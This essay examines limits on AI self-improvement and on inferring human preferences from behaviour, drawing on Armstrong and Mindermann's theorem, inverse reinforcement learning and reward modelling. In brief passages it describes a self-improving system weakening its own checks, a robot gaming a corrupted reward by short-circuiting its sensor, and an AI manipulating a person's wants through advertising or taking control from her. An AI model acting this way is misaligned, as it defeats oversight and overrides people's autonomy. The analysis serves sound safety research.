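According to the paper's subtitle, self-improvement and a technological "singularity" are not near without "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit models such as programs or equations and testing them. A neural network that did this would qualify. Zenil and colleagues describe the frontier models Fable and Astra as no longer purely statistical, so their argument about closed loops gives little reason to expect AI development as a whole to stall. A harder problem remains when the system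 must also improve its own checks, because it could make them easier to pass.

### What a sealed system can learn

A rule about information explains why the outside check matters. As Ebtekar and colleagues proved in the second theorem mentioned earlier, no short program can be expected to create information that the learner lacks. Their result builds on similar ones by Leonid Levin and Nikolay Vereshchagin. Let *r* be a program that can consult the learner's background information *q* and toss coins, let *p* be whatever it produces, and let *x* be the data to be predicted. Then

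average of *MI*<sup>*q*</sup>(*p* : *x*) ≤ |*r*| + *c*

The left-hand side is the average amount of new information about the data in the program's output, |*r*| is the program's length in bits, and *c* is a fixed constant. A 100-bit program therefore cannot be expected to supply much more than 100 bits of new information about next year's football results. The same theorem shows that it cannot be expected to supply much more information about those results than it already contains.

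The proof resembles the earlier bound on the regret of Solomonoff induction. The mixture already includes the strategy of running *r* and using the result to predict, so that strategy can beat the mixture by only about |*r*| bits.

Yampolskiy reports a related argument by Matt Mahoney. If a program rewrites itself *n* times without outside input, the original program and the number *n* are enough to describe the final version. A number up to a million takes about 20 bits to write, so a million rewrites add almost nothing to the length of the shortest description. Yampolskiy concludes that the system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

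A short description can take an enormous amount of work to use, so that conclusion does not follow. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but nobody can find the best moves just by reading the rules. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and gained its skill by computing some of their consequences.

Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list that contains a single 1 among zeros. A list of 1,024 entries contains 10 bits of information about the position of the 1. Someone who has read half the entries has, on average, 5.5 of those bits. Reading further gives the reader more of this information without adding any to the list.

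The theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues leaves out such differences because it allows the learner unlimited computing time. They remark that with infinite computation, even Plato might have discovered the transformer. With finite computation, a learner can approximate their ideal predictor by running all programs side by side, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of its length. Matching a 300-bit predictor could then take about 2<sup>300</sup> times as long as running that predictor directly. A shortcut around this search would be extremely valuable even if it contained no new information in the theorem's sense.

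The rule limits what a sealed system can learn about the world, such as whether a new drug is safe. The system can still find a faster algorithm or a proof, since those follow from what it already has. A system with sensors, laboratories or internet access is not sealed, so it can also learn new facts about the world.

### Understanding and trusting a successor

Yampolskiy lists several obstacles that arise because the system works on itself. A machine might be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain. Holding a complete model of itself would also take all its memory, leaving none for the results. These arguments limit self-improvement only if redesign requires complete self-understanding. People build better neural networks without being able to explain most of what happens inside them, and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved by testing its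 changes.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, unless it is inconsistent. This is a problem for a machine that will build a successor only after proving the successor's reasoning sound, if both use the same formal system. A machine that relies on tests does not need such a proof, but it lacks the assurance a proof would give.

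Another obstacle is the procrastination paradox. If making a useful change tomorrow is as good as making it today, a system could postpone the change forever. The argument assumes that the system loses nothing by waiting, so a system that values the extra work it could do by improving sooner has a reason to act now.

Yampolskiy also claims that no change is strictly an improvement, because every gain in one area means a loss in another. But earlier in the paper he counts solving the same problems faster as an improvement, which need not involve any loss. He is right that a general system may face hard comparisons, for example between a version better at chess and one better at poker. His worry that harmless-looking bugs could build up like mutations is also reasonable, since tests that miss each bug may miss the accumulation too.

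He offers a short proof that self-improvement is impossible, but it redefines "can solve" to include anything the program could learn to solve. He argues that if a program cannot solve a problem but could rewrite itself into one that can, then the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along. The same reasoning would imply that a child who cannot read can never learn to.

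### How far and how fast

Even a system that avoids all these problems would eventually reach a limit. Yampolskiy cites physical limits on computation set by the speed of light, quantum noise and the supply of matter, but adds that we are far from running out of matter for computers. Performance on some tasks also cannot improve past a certain point. For example, programs already play checkers perfectly, so more intelligence could not improve their play. Some problems have no general solution method, and others probably take too long to solve exactly in the worst case.

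*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines the pace of improvement. In a common economic model, capability *A* grows at a rate of *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>. If *r* is greater than 1, capability passes every finite level before a certain date. Few if any researchers expect this to happen literally, but many use the model to describe growth before it reaches some limit.

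In the model, improvement is continuous, but real improvement comes in rounds. Someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help build the next one, and the paper calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some positive minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so the total is still finite by then.

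Growth therefore approaches a vertical line only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and capability grows without bound as the rounds continue. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The faster computers let them achieve the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

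A self-improving system cannot grow without limit in a finite time if its rounds of improvement shorten too slowly. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit, although about 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years. No finite gain per round, however large, can make up for this. But if the rounds shorten slightly faster, even small and diminishing gains can be enough.

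Forethought thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Designing the successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around its language model in seconds, but the gains from doing so would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same.

Growth can be faster than exponential even with a minimum generation time. Suppose each generation takes a year and adds the square of the present capability. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth year. Forethought thinks a plausible path is exponential growth at a human pace, then a period of acceleration as AI shortens the generations, then faster exponential growth at a machine pace, then a plateau. The plateau could come well before any ultimate limit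 on intelligence, for example because of the type of hardware or a lack of suitable training data.

It is hard to tell from early data which path a system is on. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, but capability would never become infinite at a finite date if that pattern continued. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete could become infinite once a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested, even if the system still lacked other abilities. Forethought suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times.

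The generation-time argument makes the most extreme form of growth less likely, but it does not show that self-improvement would be slow or safe. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

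## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

However capable an AI becomes, it can serve people only if it has some idea of what they want. It could try to learn this by watching what they do. Suppose Dana eats in a canteen that offers cake and fruit every day, and she always takes the cake. Her choices fit three different explanations. She may want cake and choose well, want fruit and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing in particular and follow the fixed rule "take the cake".

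Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) write each such explanation as a pair (*p*, *R*) in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, a version of their paper on Occam's razor. Here *p* is a planner, which can turn any reward function into a policy, and *R* is one particular reward function. A pair is compatible with Dana's behaviour when *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the policy she actually follows.

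| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cake, chooses well | 1 | −1 | Take the option with the highest reward |
| Wants fruit, chooses as badly as possible | −1 | 1 | Take the option with the lowest reward |
| Wants nothing, follows a rule | 0 | 0 | Take the cake, whatever the rewards |

All three pairs give the same policy, but an AI that believed the first would serve Dana cake, one that believed the second would serve her fruit, and one that believed the third would have no reason to serve her either.

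Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows Dana's whole policy, including what she would do in situations she has never faced. The observer can therefore predict her perfectly, and the problem of unseen cases does not arise.

### Every reward function fits

Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* gives *p*(*R*) = π. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Dana's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function, including one that rewards the canteen burning down.

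Her behaviour rules out some planners. For example, the planner "always take the fruit" never produces her policy, so it cannot be hers. But any planner that produces her policy for at least one reward function remains possible.

Suppose, in a small version of the problem, that the rewards for cake and fruit can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine reward functions. A planner picks cake or fruit for each of the nine, so there are 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, planners and 4,608 pairs of a planner and a reward function. For each reward function, exactly 256 planners pick cake. If all pairs were equally likely at the start, each reward function would therefore still have a probability of one in nine after Dana took the cake.

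An observer who starts with unequal probabilities can learn something, but only from the first cake. Suppose the observer thinks Dana is equally likely to want cake or fruit and, separately, gives a 90% chance that she chooses well and a 10% chance that she chooses as badly as possible. After she chooses cake once, the probability that she wants cake is 90%, which is the observer's starting probability that she chooses well. It is still 90% after she chooses cake a thousand more times, because she would do so whether she wanted cake and chose well or wanted fruit and chose badly.

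### Units, environments and rationality

Researchers already knew that a person's behaviour leaves some doubt about their rewards. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) assumed that the person always chooses optimally and separated the harmless doubts from those that further observation can remove.

The harmless uncertainty is mainly about units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four desserts lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as prices mean the same in cents as in dollars. No observation can show which numbers are the real ones, but it doesn't matter. Amin and Singh also set aside the possibility that the person is indifferent to everything, which would be consistent with any behaviour.

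Other doubts arise because the observer has seen too few environments. Dana's choice of cake over fruit does not show how strongly she prefers it. Suppose she likes cake best, fruit second and custard least. The observer can offer her a choice between fruit and a gamble that yields either cake or custard, and adjust the odds after each answer. Each answer halves the range in which the reward for fruit can lie, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of the distance between the rewards for custard and cake. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design the environments freely needs only a few experiments to learn the reward function, apart from its units.

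More data from a single environment would not achieve this. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem for the case where the observer knows both the environment and how rewards lead to actions. Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for action *a* in situation *s*, let *s*′ be the situation that follows, and let β be the weight given to rewards one step later. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each situation. Then the reward function

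*r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − β × (the expected value of Φ(*s*′))

produces exactly the same behaviour as *r*. If we ignore the discount β, one such change adds 1 to Dana's reward for walking to the dessert counter and subtracts 1 from the reward for either dessert. Her total is the same as before, so she behaves the same way. But in a canteen where she could walk to the counter and leave with nothing, she would collect the extra 1 without the later deduction, so the two reward functions could predict different behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier work showing that observations from several environments reduce this ambiguity.

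Armstrong and Mindermann add the doubt about how rational the person is, which new environments do not resolve. Someone who wanted the exact opposite of what Dana wants, and who always picked the worst option by their own standards, would make the same choice as Dana from every menu and every gamble. The option with the lowest expected value of −*R* always has the highest expected value of *R*. The fixed-rule explanation also still fits her choices, since the rule can specify what she does in each new environment. Of the three doubts, about units, environments and rationality, only the last both remains after unlimited observation and affects what an AI should do for her.

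In practice, researchers assume a planner. Economists and machine learning researchers both infer preferences by supposing that people maximise expected reward, with some variation that looks random from outside (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). This can work well. Google Maps used 110 million trips to fit a model of which routes travellers prefer, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Travellers are probably fairly good at choosing routes, so the assumption is roughly right in this case. But Skalse and Abate point out that the relationship between human preferences and behaviour is so complex that any simple planner will be wrong in some cases.

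Owain Evans and colleagues tried a short list of planners instead of one. In their simulations, an agent heading for a vegetarian café could pass a doughnut shop and go in. It may like doughnuts best, or it may have meant to eat at the café and failed to foresee the temptation. The researchers inferred preferences fairly well, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that they allowed only six planners, none of which chose badly on purpose. Even then, one of the study's conclusions was that either the agent's choices were very noisy or it did not know about its own inconsistency.

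Amin and Singh's remedy also requires that the reward for an outcome doesn't depend on what else was on offer. In 2007, the economists Kőszegi and Rabin dropped that requirement in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* and showed that choices then cannot reveal well-being, even with fully rational people and unlimited data. Suppose Dana is happiest eating fruit when there is no cake, less happy eating cake when both are on offer, and least happy eating fruit while the cake tempts her. She rationally takes the cake when both are on offer, but she would be better off in a canteen that sold only fruit. Asking her to choose between canteens might not reveal this, because choosing the fruit-only one would mean admitting that she can't resist cake, and she might dislike that even more.

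### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose an AI has watched Dana and now orders her desserts for ten days. If she wants cake, each cake is worth 1 to her and each piece of fruit −1, so ten cakes give a total of 10 and ten pieces of fruit a total of −10. If she wants fruit, the totals are reversed. The table shows the AI's regret, which is how far each order's total falls below the best possible total for her.

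| Order | Regret if she wants cake | Regret if she wants fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cakes | 0 | 20 |
| Ten pieces of fruit | 20 | 0 |
| Five of each | 10 | 10 |

The two regrets in each row add up to 20, so the larger one is never below 10. The general theorem is that for any policy π the AI might follow,

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × (the largest worst-case regret of any policy)

The proof pairs each reward function *R* with its negative, −*R*. A policy that earns a total of *x* under *R* earns −*x* under −*R*, so its two regrets add up to the same amount for every policy, as in the table. This sum equals the regret of the worst policy for *R*, because that policy is the best one for −*R* and has zero regret there. For the *R* with the largest sum, at least one of the AI's two regrets must be at least half that sum. By Theorem 1, observing Dana cannot rule out either *R* or −*R*.

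The bound follows an earlier theorem about machines that receive false reward signals, from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's example, a house robot discovers that it gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. The robot could suspect a fault and bake cakes instead. But if every kind of fault is possible, the reward for baking might be false and the reward for the shower genuine.

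When Armstrong and Mindermann submitted their paper to the 2018 NIPS conference, one reviewer objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved this result. The unknown planner distorts the evidence about a person's wants just as an unknown fault distorts a reward signal. After reading Armstrong and Mindermann's response, the reviewer still saw little novelty in the theorem and advised them to emphasise their result about simplicity instead. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same arithmetic. If an agent does not know which of two states gives the reward, it can do no better in the worst case than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

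The bound applies only to the worst case. An observer who is 90% sure that Dana wants cake expects a regret of 2 from ordering ten cakes and 10 from ordering five of each, so ordering cake is better on average. But the observer must base that 90% on something other than her behaviour.

The ambiguity is more troubling if the AI can change what people do. Suppose it can run advertisements that make Dana take the cheapest biscuits every day. She may now want biscuits, or she may still want cake and the AI has overridden her choice. Both explanations fit everything she does before and after the advertisements. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI that gives even a small probability to the first explanation may expect to gain by creating wants that are easy to satisfy. They also draw the "darker" conclusion that the robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control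 away from that person.

### Why a preference for simplicity fails

Most people would reject the idea that Dana wants fruit and always chooses as badly as possible, because it seems contrived. One might expect a preference for simple explanations to rule it out too, because giving simple functions more weight is enough to make some search methods better than others.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy π but give no useful account of what the person wants.

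- The planner follows π whatever the reward function is, and the reward is zero for everything.
- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for doing anything else.
- The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for doing anything else.

On the second account, for example, all Dana wants is to do exactly what she does, so every choice she makes is perfect.

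The three degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Running the simplest pair's planner on its reward function gives π, so adding a short instruction such as "run this and treat the result as a fixed rule" to a program for that pair gives a program for the first degenerate pair. Similar instructions produce the other two. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and no such instruction takes more than 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

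A second result is that reversing both the planner and the reward function in a compatible pair gives another compatible pair. Let −*p* be the planner that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. Suppose Dana really wants to eat healthily but gives in to any cake she can see. In the reversed pair, she wants to eat unhealthily, and her planner reverses whatever she wants and then gives in to cake. The reversed pair takes only two more minus signs to write down, so we can hardly use simplicity to tell what she wants from the exact opposite.

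Both results require a programming language in which these operations add only a few bits, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a reasonable language. The operations are short in ordinary languages, since a simple loop can find the largest or smallest number in a list. Someone could design a language in which a minus sign takes a thousand characters, and a simplicity prior based on that language would separate the true pair from its reverse. But that distinction would come from the designer's choices and not from anything about Dana.

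A pair that is nearly as simple as another can still be far less probable. In a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit, a pair that is 100 bits longer than another has about 10<sup>30</sup> times less weight. The conference reviewer raised the related problem that the paper gave no upper limit on the constant that stands for these extra bits. If the constant is large, the degenerate pairs could count as close to the minimum complexity even though an enormous number of pairs are simpler.

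This matters less for the reversed pair, which needs very few extra bits. The two pairs may still differ by, say, five bits, which would make one 32 times as probable as the other. But reversing a pair twice restores the original, so nothing guarantees that the true pair is the shorter one.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count running time. The fixed-rule pair runs about as fast as the policy itself, so counting time doesn't put it at a disadvantage. The second pair is slower, because its planner has to run the policy once for every available action to find the one with the highest reward. With two desserts this doubles the running time, but a measure that adds the logarithm of the time would increase by only one bit. The planner can avoid this extra work if it can read the reward function's code,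 because it can then find the policy inside and run it once.

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function would also fail, because each degenerate pair has one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a new pair that explains Dana's behaviour in half of the situations by a fixed rule and in the other half by a wish to do what she does.

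### The step without a proof

A learner that prefers simplicity would pick a degenerate pair over the true one only if the true one were more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann prove Theorem 1 and the regret bound outright, and the results about degenerate and reversed pairs for reasonable languages. But in this version of their paper, they only conjecture that any pair people would accept as a sensible account of someone's wants and mistakes is well above the minimum complexity.

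The first of their three arguments for this is that human mistakes are intricate. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true pair would have to specify the size of every such bias in every situation, whereas the degenerate pairs set a person's mistakes to zero everywhere or to the same amount at every step.

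The second argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, people within one culture disagree about which choices are rational, and the order of questions can change how a person describes their own values. Any division of behaviour into wants and mistakes therefore seems to contain information that the behaviour does not. The third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to make this division and have not found one.

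These arguments make the conjecture plausible but do not prove it. A person's behaviour is also extremely complex, so showing that the true pair is complex does not show that it is more complex than the behaviour. Dana's brain might work out what to do from something like wants and a planner. If so, the shortest program for her behaviour would contain the true pair, and the fixed-rule explanation would be slightly longer because it would need that program plus an extra instruction. The proved results do not rule this out. The failure to find a simple method is also weak evidence, since nobody has had a complete description of a person's policy to work from.

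In the version they submitted to the conference, Armstrong and Mindermann replaced part of the conjecture with the explicit assumption that describing a person's behaviour and biases together takes at least 5*C* more bits than describing the behaviour alone, where *C* is the constant for short operations. If *C* is 100, that is 500 bits. The reviewer who had asked about the constant called this a strong assumption without a justification, and suspected Armstrong and Mindermann of choosing the 5 to make the proof work. The reviewer later found the explanation in their response convincing and raised the paper's score.

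Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people. Theorem 1 needs no such evidence because it holds for every policy. The objection is stronger against the conjecture, which depends on what human minds are like. The same reviewer observed that existing methods perform well enough without recovering the true reward. That is a fair point if the aim is to copy skilled behaviour, but not if the aim is to find out where a person's behaviour fails to serve them.

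The result about reversed pairs does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the true pair is the simplest, its exact opposite is only a few bits more complex.

### How the theorem differs from the averaging theorems

| | Averaging theorems | Theorem on values |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner lacks | The outputs for unseen cases | The reward function behind a policy it knows completely |
| Kind of average | Every target function counts equally | None |
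| Effect of more data | Unseen cases become seen ones | None, since the policy is already known |
| How mistakes come to light | The next case can contradict a prediction | No behaviour can contradict a compatible pair |
| Effect of preferring simplicity | Some methods become better than others | A pair and its opposite stay almost level |

Theorem 1 involves no average, so it applies even though real people are not a random sample of all possible agents. It also applies in a structured world, because any order in Dana's life already shows in her policy, which the observer knows. The reply that real people seldom choose as badly as possible is reasonable, but it is a claim about how wants lead to actions, and behaviour cannot supply that kind of information.

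The regret bound is closer to the textbook theorem that every learner does badly on some task. Both results are about the worst case, and both proofs pair each possibility with an opposite that looks the same to the learner.

Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why Occam's razor does not have this problem in physics. It compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment could tell the two theories apart, but it doesn't matter which one an engineer believes, because both give the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions for ever, but an AI that set out to satisfy one might act very differently from an AI that set out to satisfy the other.

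A commenter on the post gives two examples. An AI might conclude that someone who drinks coffee every morning would rather not drink it, and does so only because they can't wake up without it. By similar reasoning, it might conclude that people who have never tried heroin want it and are mistaken not to take it, since they would act as if they wanted it once they had tried it. Most people would accept the first inference and reject the second, although both can fit the behaviour perfectly.

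### From "is" to "ought"

The averaging theorems resemble Hume's problem of induction. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their own theorem with a different argument in his *Treatise*, that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Here Dana's behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought", because it determines what an AI ought to do for her. To infer her reward function from her behaviour, the AI needs an assumption about how her wants influence her actions.

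The parallel is inexact because Hume was writing about morality, whereas it may simply be a fact about Dana that she likes cake. If so, evidence other than her behaviour might reveal it, such as how her brain reaches decisions.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which such evidence would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls, matching his bet. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that his hand is better. She acts the same way in both cases, even though her rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could read the program behind her decision could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, provided they knew what each part of the program stood for.

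Armstrong took up that condition in a later talk. He described a simple agent in which observations feed into knowledge, and knowledge and preferences together determine actions. Without the labels, an outsider could swap "knowledge" and "preferences" and the diagram would still make sense. Daniel Filan, in the audience, suggested that not everything in the head that affects decisions should count as a preference. Armstrong agreed, and said that each assumption about the agent's structure rules out a huge number of possibilities, but that the assumptions in his example did not rule out nearly enough.

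In another of Armstrong's examples, an everyday one, a programmer builds a clickbait filter, notices that it has removed a good article, and corrects this as an obvious bug. In Armstrong's view, the programmer is putting their own values into the system. This works fairly well because people's values tend to be similar, but the data did not show that the removal was a mistake.

People make such judgements about one another all the time, and they often agree. Dana's friends might all say that she would like to eat less cake. Theorem 1 applies to people as well as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. An AI with those assumptions could use the same evidence as Dana's friends.

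## What makes human values learnable in practice

A waiter who sees a customer put sugar in their soup and grimace will probably infer that the customer meant to add salt. People work out one another's wishes and mistakes by relying on shared normative assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a machine with a small set of such assumptions could learn the rest from data.

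Their Theorem 1 does not rule out learning human values, because developers can build in the assumptions this requires, and a machine may be able to learn some of them from evidence other than people's choices.

### Assuming that people choose roughly well

The most common assumption is that people usually choose what is better for them and make random mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. If *V*(*a*) is the value of option *a* to the person, the probability of choosing it is

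*P*(*a*) = *e*<sup>*kV*(*a*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *e*<sup>*kV*(*b*)</sup>

The sum runs over all the options, and *k* is a positive number that measures how reliably the person picks the better one. This is the near-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality. If cake is worth 1 to Dana, fruit is worth −1 and *k* is 1, she takes the cake 88% of the time. An observer can also infer from the 88% that the two values differ by 2. Because *k* is positive, the model rules out the explanation that Dana wants fruit but chooses as badly as possible.

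Developers use the same formula to train chatbots on human comparisons. A person sees two answers and picks one. The developers then fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, so that the formula gives the recorded choices a high probability. An answer that scores 1 point more than its rival should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points more should win 95%. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

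The model goes wrong when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If Dana wants to eat healthily but gives in to cake on most days, the formula implies that she wants cake, and each time she eats it strengthens that conclusion. Raters have similar habits. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews evidence that people prefer answers that agree with them and overestimate how factual assertive answers are. Programs trained to mimic human ratings give longer answers higher scores. A rater who picks the longer answer may want the detail or may mistake length for quality, but the formula treats the choice as a sign of higher value in both cases.

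### When the assumption is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the near-rational model can tolerate. One is a wrong value of *k*. If Dana takes cake 88% of the time and the observer sets *k* to 2 instead of 1, the inferred gap is 1 instead of 2, but cake still comes out ahead. The model also identifies the best course of action for anyone who takes every option sometimes and the best option most often. The stricter assumption that people always choose optimally tolerates no error.

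Both assumptions require the correct discount rate, which is the rate at which a person marks down future rewards. Suppose Dana can join a savings club that costs her 899 today and pays her 1,000 tomorrow. She counts tomorrow's rewards at 90% of today's, so joining is worth −899 + 900 = 1, and she joins slightly more often than not. An observer who knows about the payout but assumes she counts tomorrow's rewards at 91% has to infer a cost of 909, because −909 + 910 is also 1. If an AI later plans for her with the inferred cost and the correct 90%, it calculates −909 + 900 = −9 and keeps her out of a club she wanted to join.

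A mistake of one percentage point matters here because a large cost and a large benefit almost cancel. With larger sums, a smaller mistake would do the same damage. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount rate can lead to conclusions that are far from correct, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They measure error from 0, where the inferred and true rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, where the rankings are exact opposites. However small the mistake in the discount rate, the worst possible error is at least 0.5. The same holds for mistakes about how actions change the environment. Published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so some mistake is likely.

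They also prove that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred rewards. If Dana takes cake 50.1% of the time, a short record of her lunches could easily show 49.9% and reverse the conclusion. The mistake would matter little to her, because she barely cares which she gets. Skalse and Abate's scale doesn't account for this, because it compares rankings and not how much is at stake.

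These are worst-case results. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of them, provided the set still includes the true one. But the results mean we can't assume that a nearly correct model of human choice is good enough.

*Human irrationality* (2021) tested the assumption in simulations. When the observer knew what kind of irrationality a simulated person had, the irrationality sometimes made the person's rewards harder to infer and sometimes made them easier. Wrongly assuming that the person chose near-rationally hurt the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one farther away, and the observer concluded that the nearby reward could not be much smaller than the distant one.

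### Learning how people plan

A machine could try to learn a planner instead of assuming one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with six simulated agents on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One agent was fully rational. Two were impatient, but only one foresaw its own temptations. Of the other three, one was short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident. Each agent also had a noisy version that chose nearly rationally according to its own estimates of value.

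A neural network had to learn the planner from 8,000 demonstrations. In the first version, it was given the rewards behind 7,000 of them and had to infer the rest. In the second, it was given none, and it first learned to imitate simulated rational agents, then adjusted its planner and its estimates of the rewards together until they fitted the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards. The table gives these scores as percentages of the maximum.

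| Simulated agent | Assume optimal choice | Assume near-rational choice | Learn planner, some rewards known | Learn planner, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Unbiased but noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Short-sighted, no noise | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Impatient, unaware of it, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. But when Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on rational agents, the average score in the second version fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. Without it, the network had no information about whether an agent was seeking rewards or avoiding them. Both versions that worked therefore depended on a normative assumption, either that the agents were close to rational or that the researchers knew what the agents wanted in some tasks.

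The network was also an imperfect planner. For the rational agent, the version with known rewards scored 86.9%, whereas an exact planning method that assumed rationality scored 98.1%. The exact method also scored at least 96% for four of the five biased agents without noise, although it ignored their biases. Most of the biases therefore did little harm in these grids, which makes the experiment a weak test of whether learning biases is worthwhile. The exact method failed badly with some noisy agents, scoring 8.7% for the unbiased one.

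Using known rewards also requires that people plan in the same way across tasks. We can be fairly sure that a tournament chess player wants to win, so we can learn from the player's blunders how they fall short at chess. But we may learn little about how the same player falls short at saving money. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

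More recent models predict human choices across a much wider range of situations. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a model trained on individual decisions from many psychology experiments, which can predict the choices of people who were not in its training data. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) disputes the broader claim that this model can simulate behaviour in any experiment, and offers counterexamples. Even a perfect model of this kind would give an observer only the person's policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already has.

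### Looking inside

An observer can examine an agent's internals to distinguish explanations that its behaviour alone cannot, as in the poker example, but only if the observer can tell which parts represent knowledge and which represent preferences.

People can supply such labels by matching internal activity to cases they already understand. If a pattern in Dana's brain appears whenever she says she is hungry and fades after lunch, it is a reasonable candidate for hunger. Researchers label the internal activity of language models in a similar way. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that a simple linear formula can detect moral concerns, such as care or fairness, from a model's internal activity, especially in its middle layers. Researchers need examples that are already correctly labeled to find such a formula.

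Internal evidence therefore still needs a normative assumption, but one assumption can cover many cases. Once observers agree on what kind of brain activity counts as wanting, they can apply the same test to cake, work and friendship. However, finding a concern inside an agent does not show that it influences what the agent does, since a person can notice that an act is unfair and do it anyway.

Another idea is to infer the planner from the brain's limits. On this view, many apparent biases are good uses of limited thinking power in the environments where our ancestors lived. Armstrong and Mindermann think this could in theory provide a prior over human planners, but consider it extremely difficult in practice. The approach also assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution optimized for. A strong taste for sugar helped people survive when food was scarce, but Dana may not want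 to act on it in a canteen.

### What people say about themselves

Dana might also say, "I wish I hadn't eaten that." People often state their wants, admit mistakes and explain one another's motives, and language models learn from an enormous amount of such text. Speech is behaviour too, so Theorem 1 still applies. Someone could in principle want cake and always lie about it. But a learner can use all this text as evidence about what people want if it makes one short assumption, that people's statements about their wants are usually sincere and fairly accurate.

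Early results were encouraging. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports that a 2023 study found a correlation of 0.95 between human ratings of 464 moral scenarios and those of the language model GPT-3.5. In a later study, people judged the moral reasoning of GPT-4o, a newer model, slightly better than an expert ethicist's.

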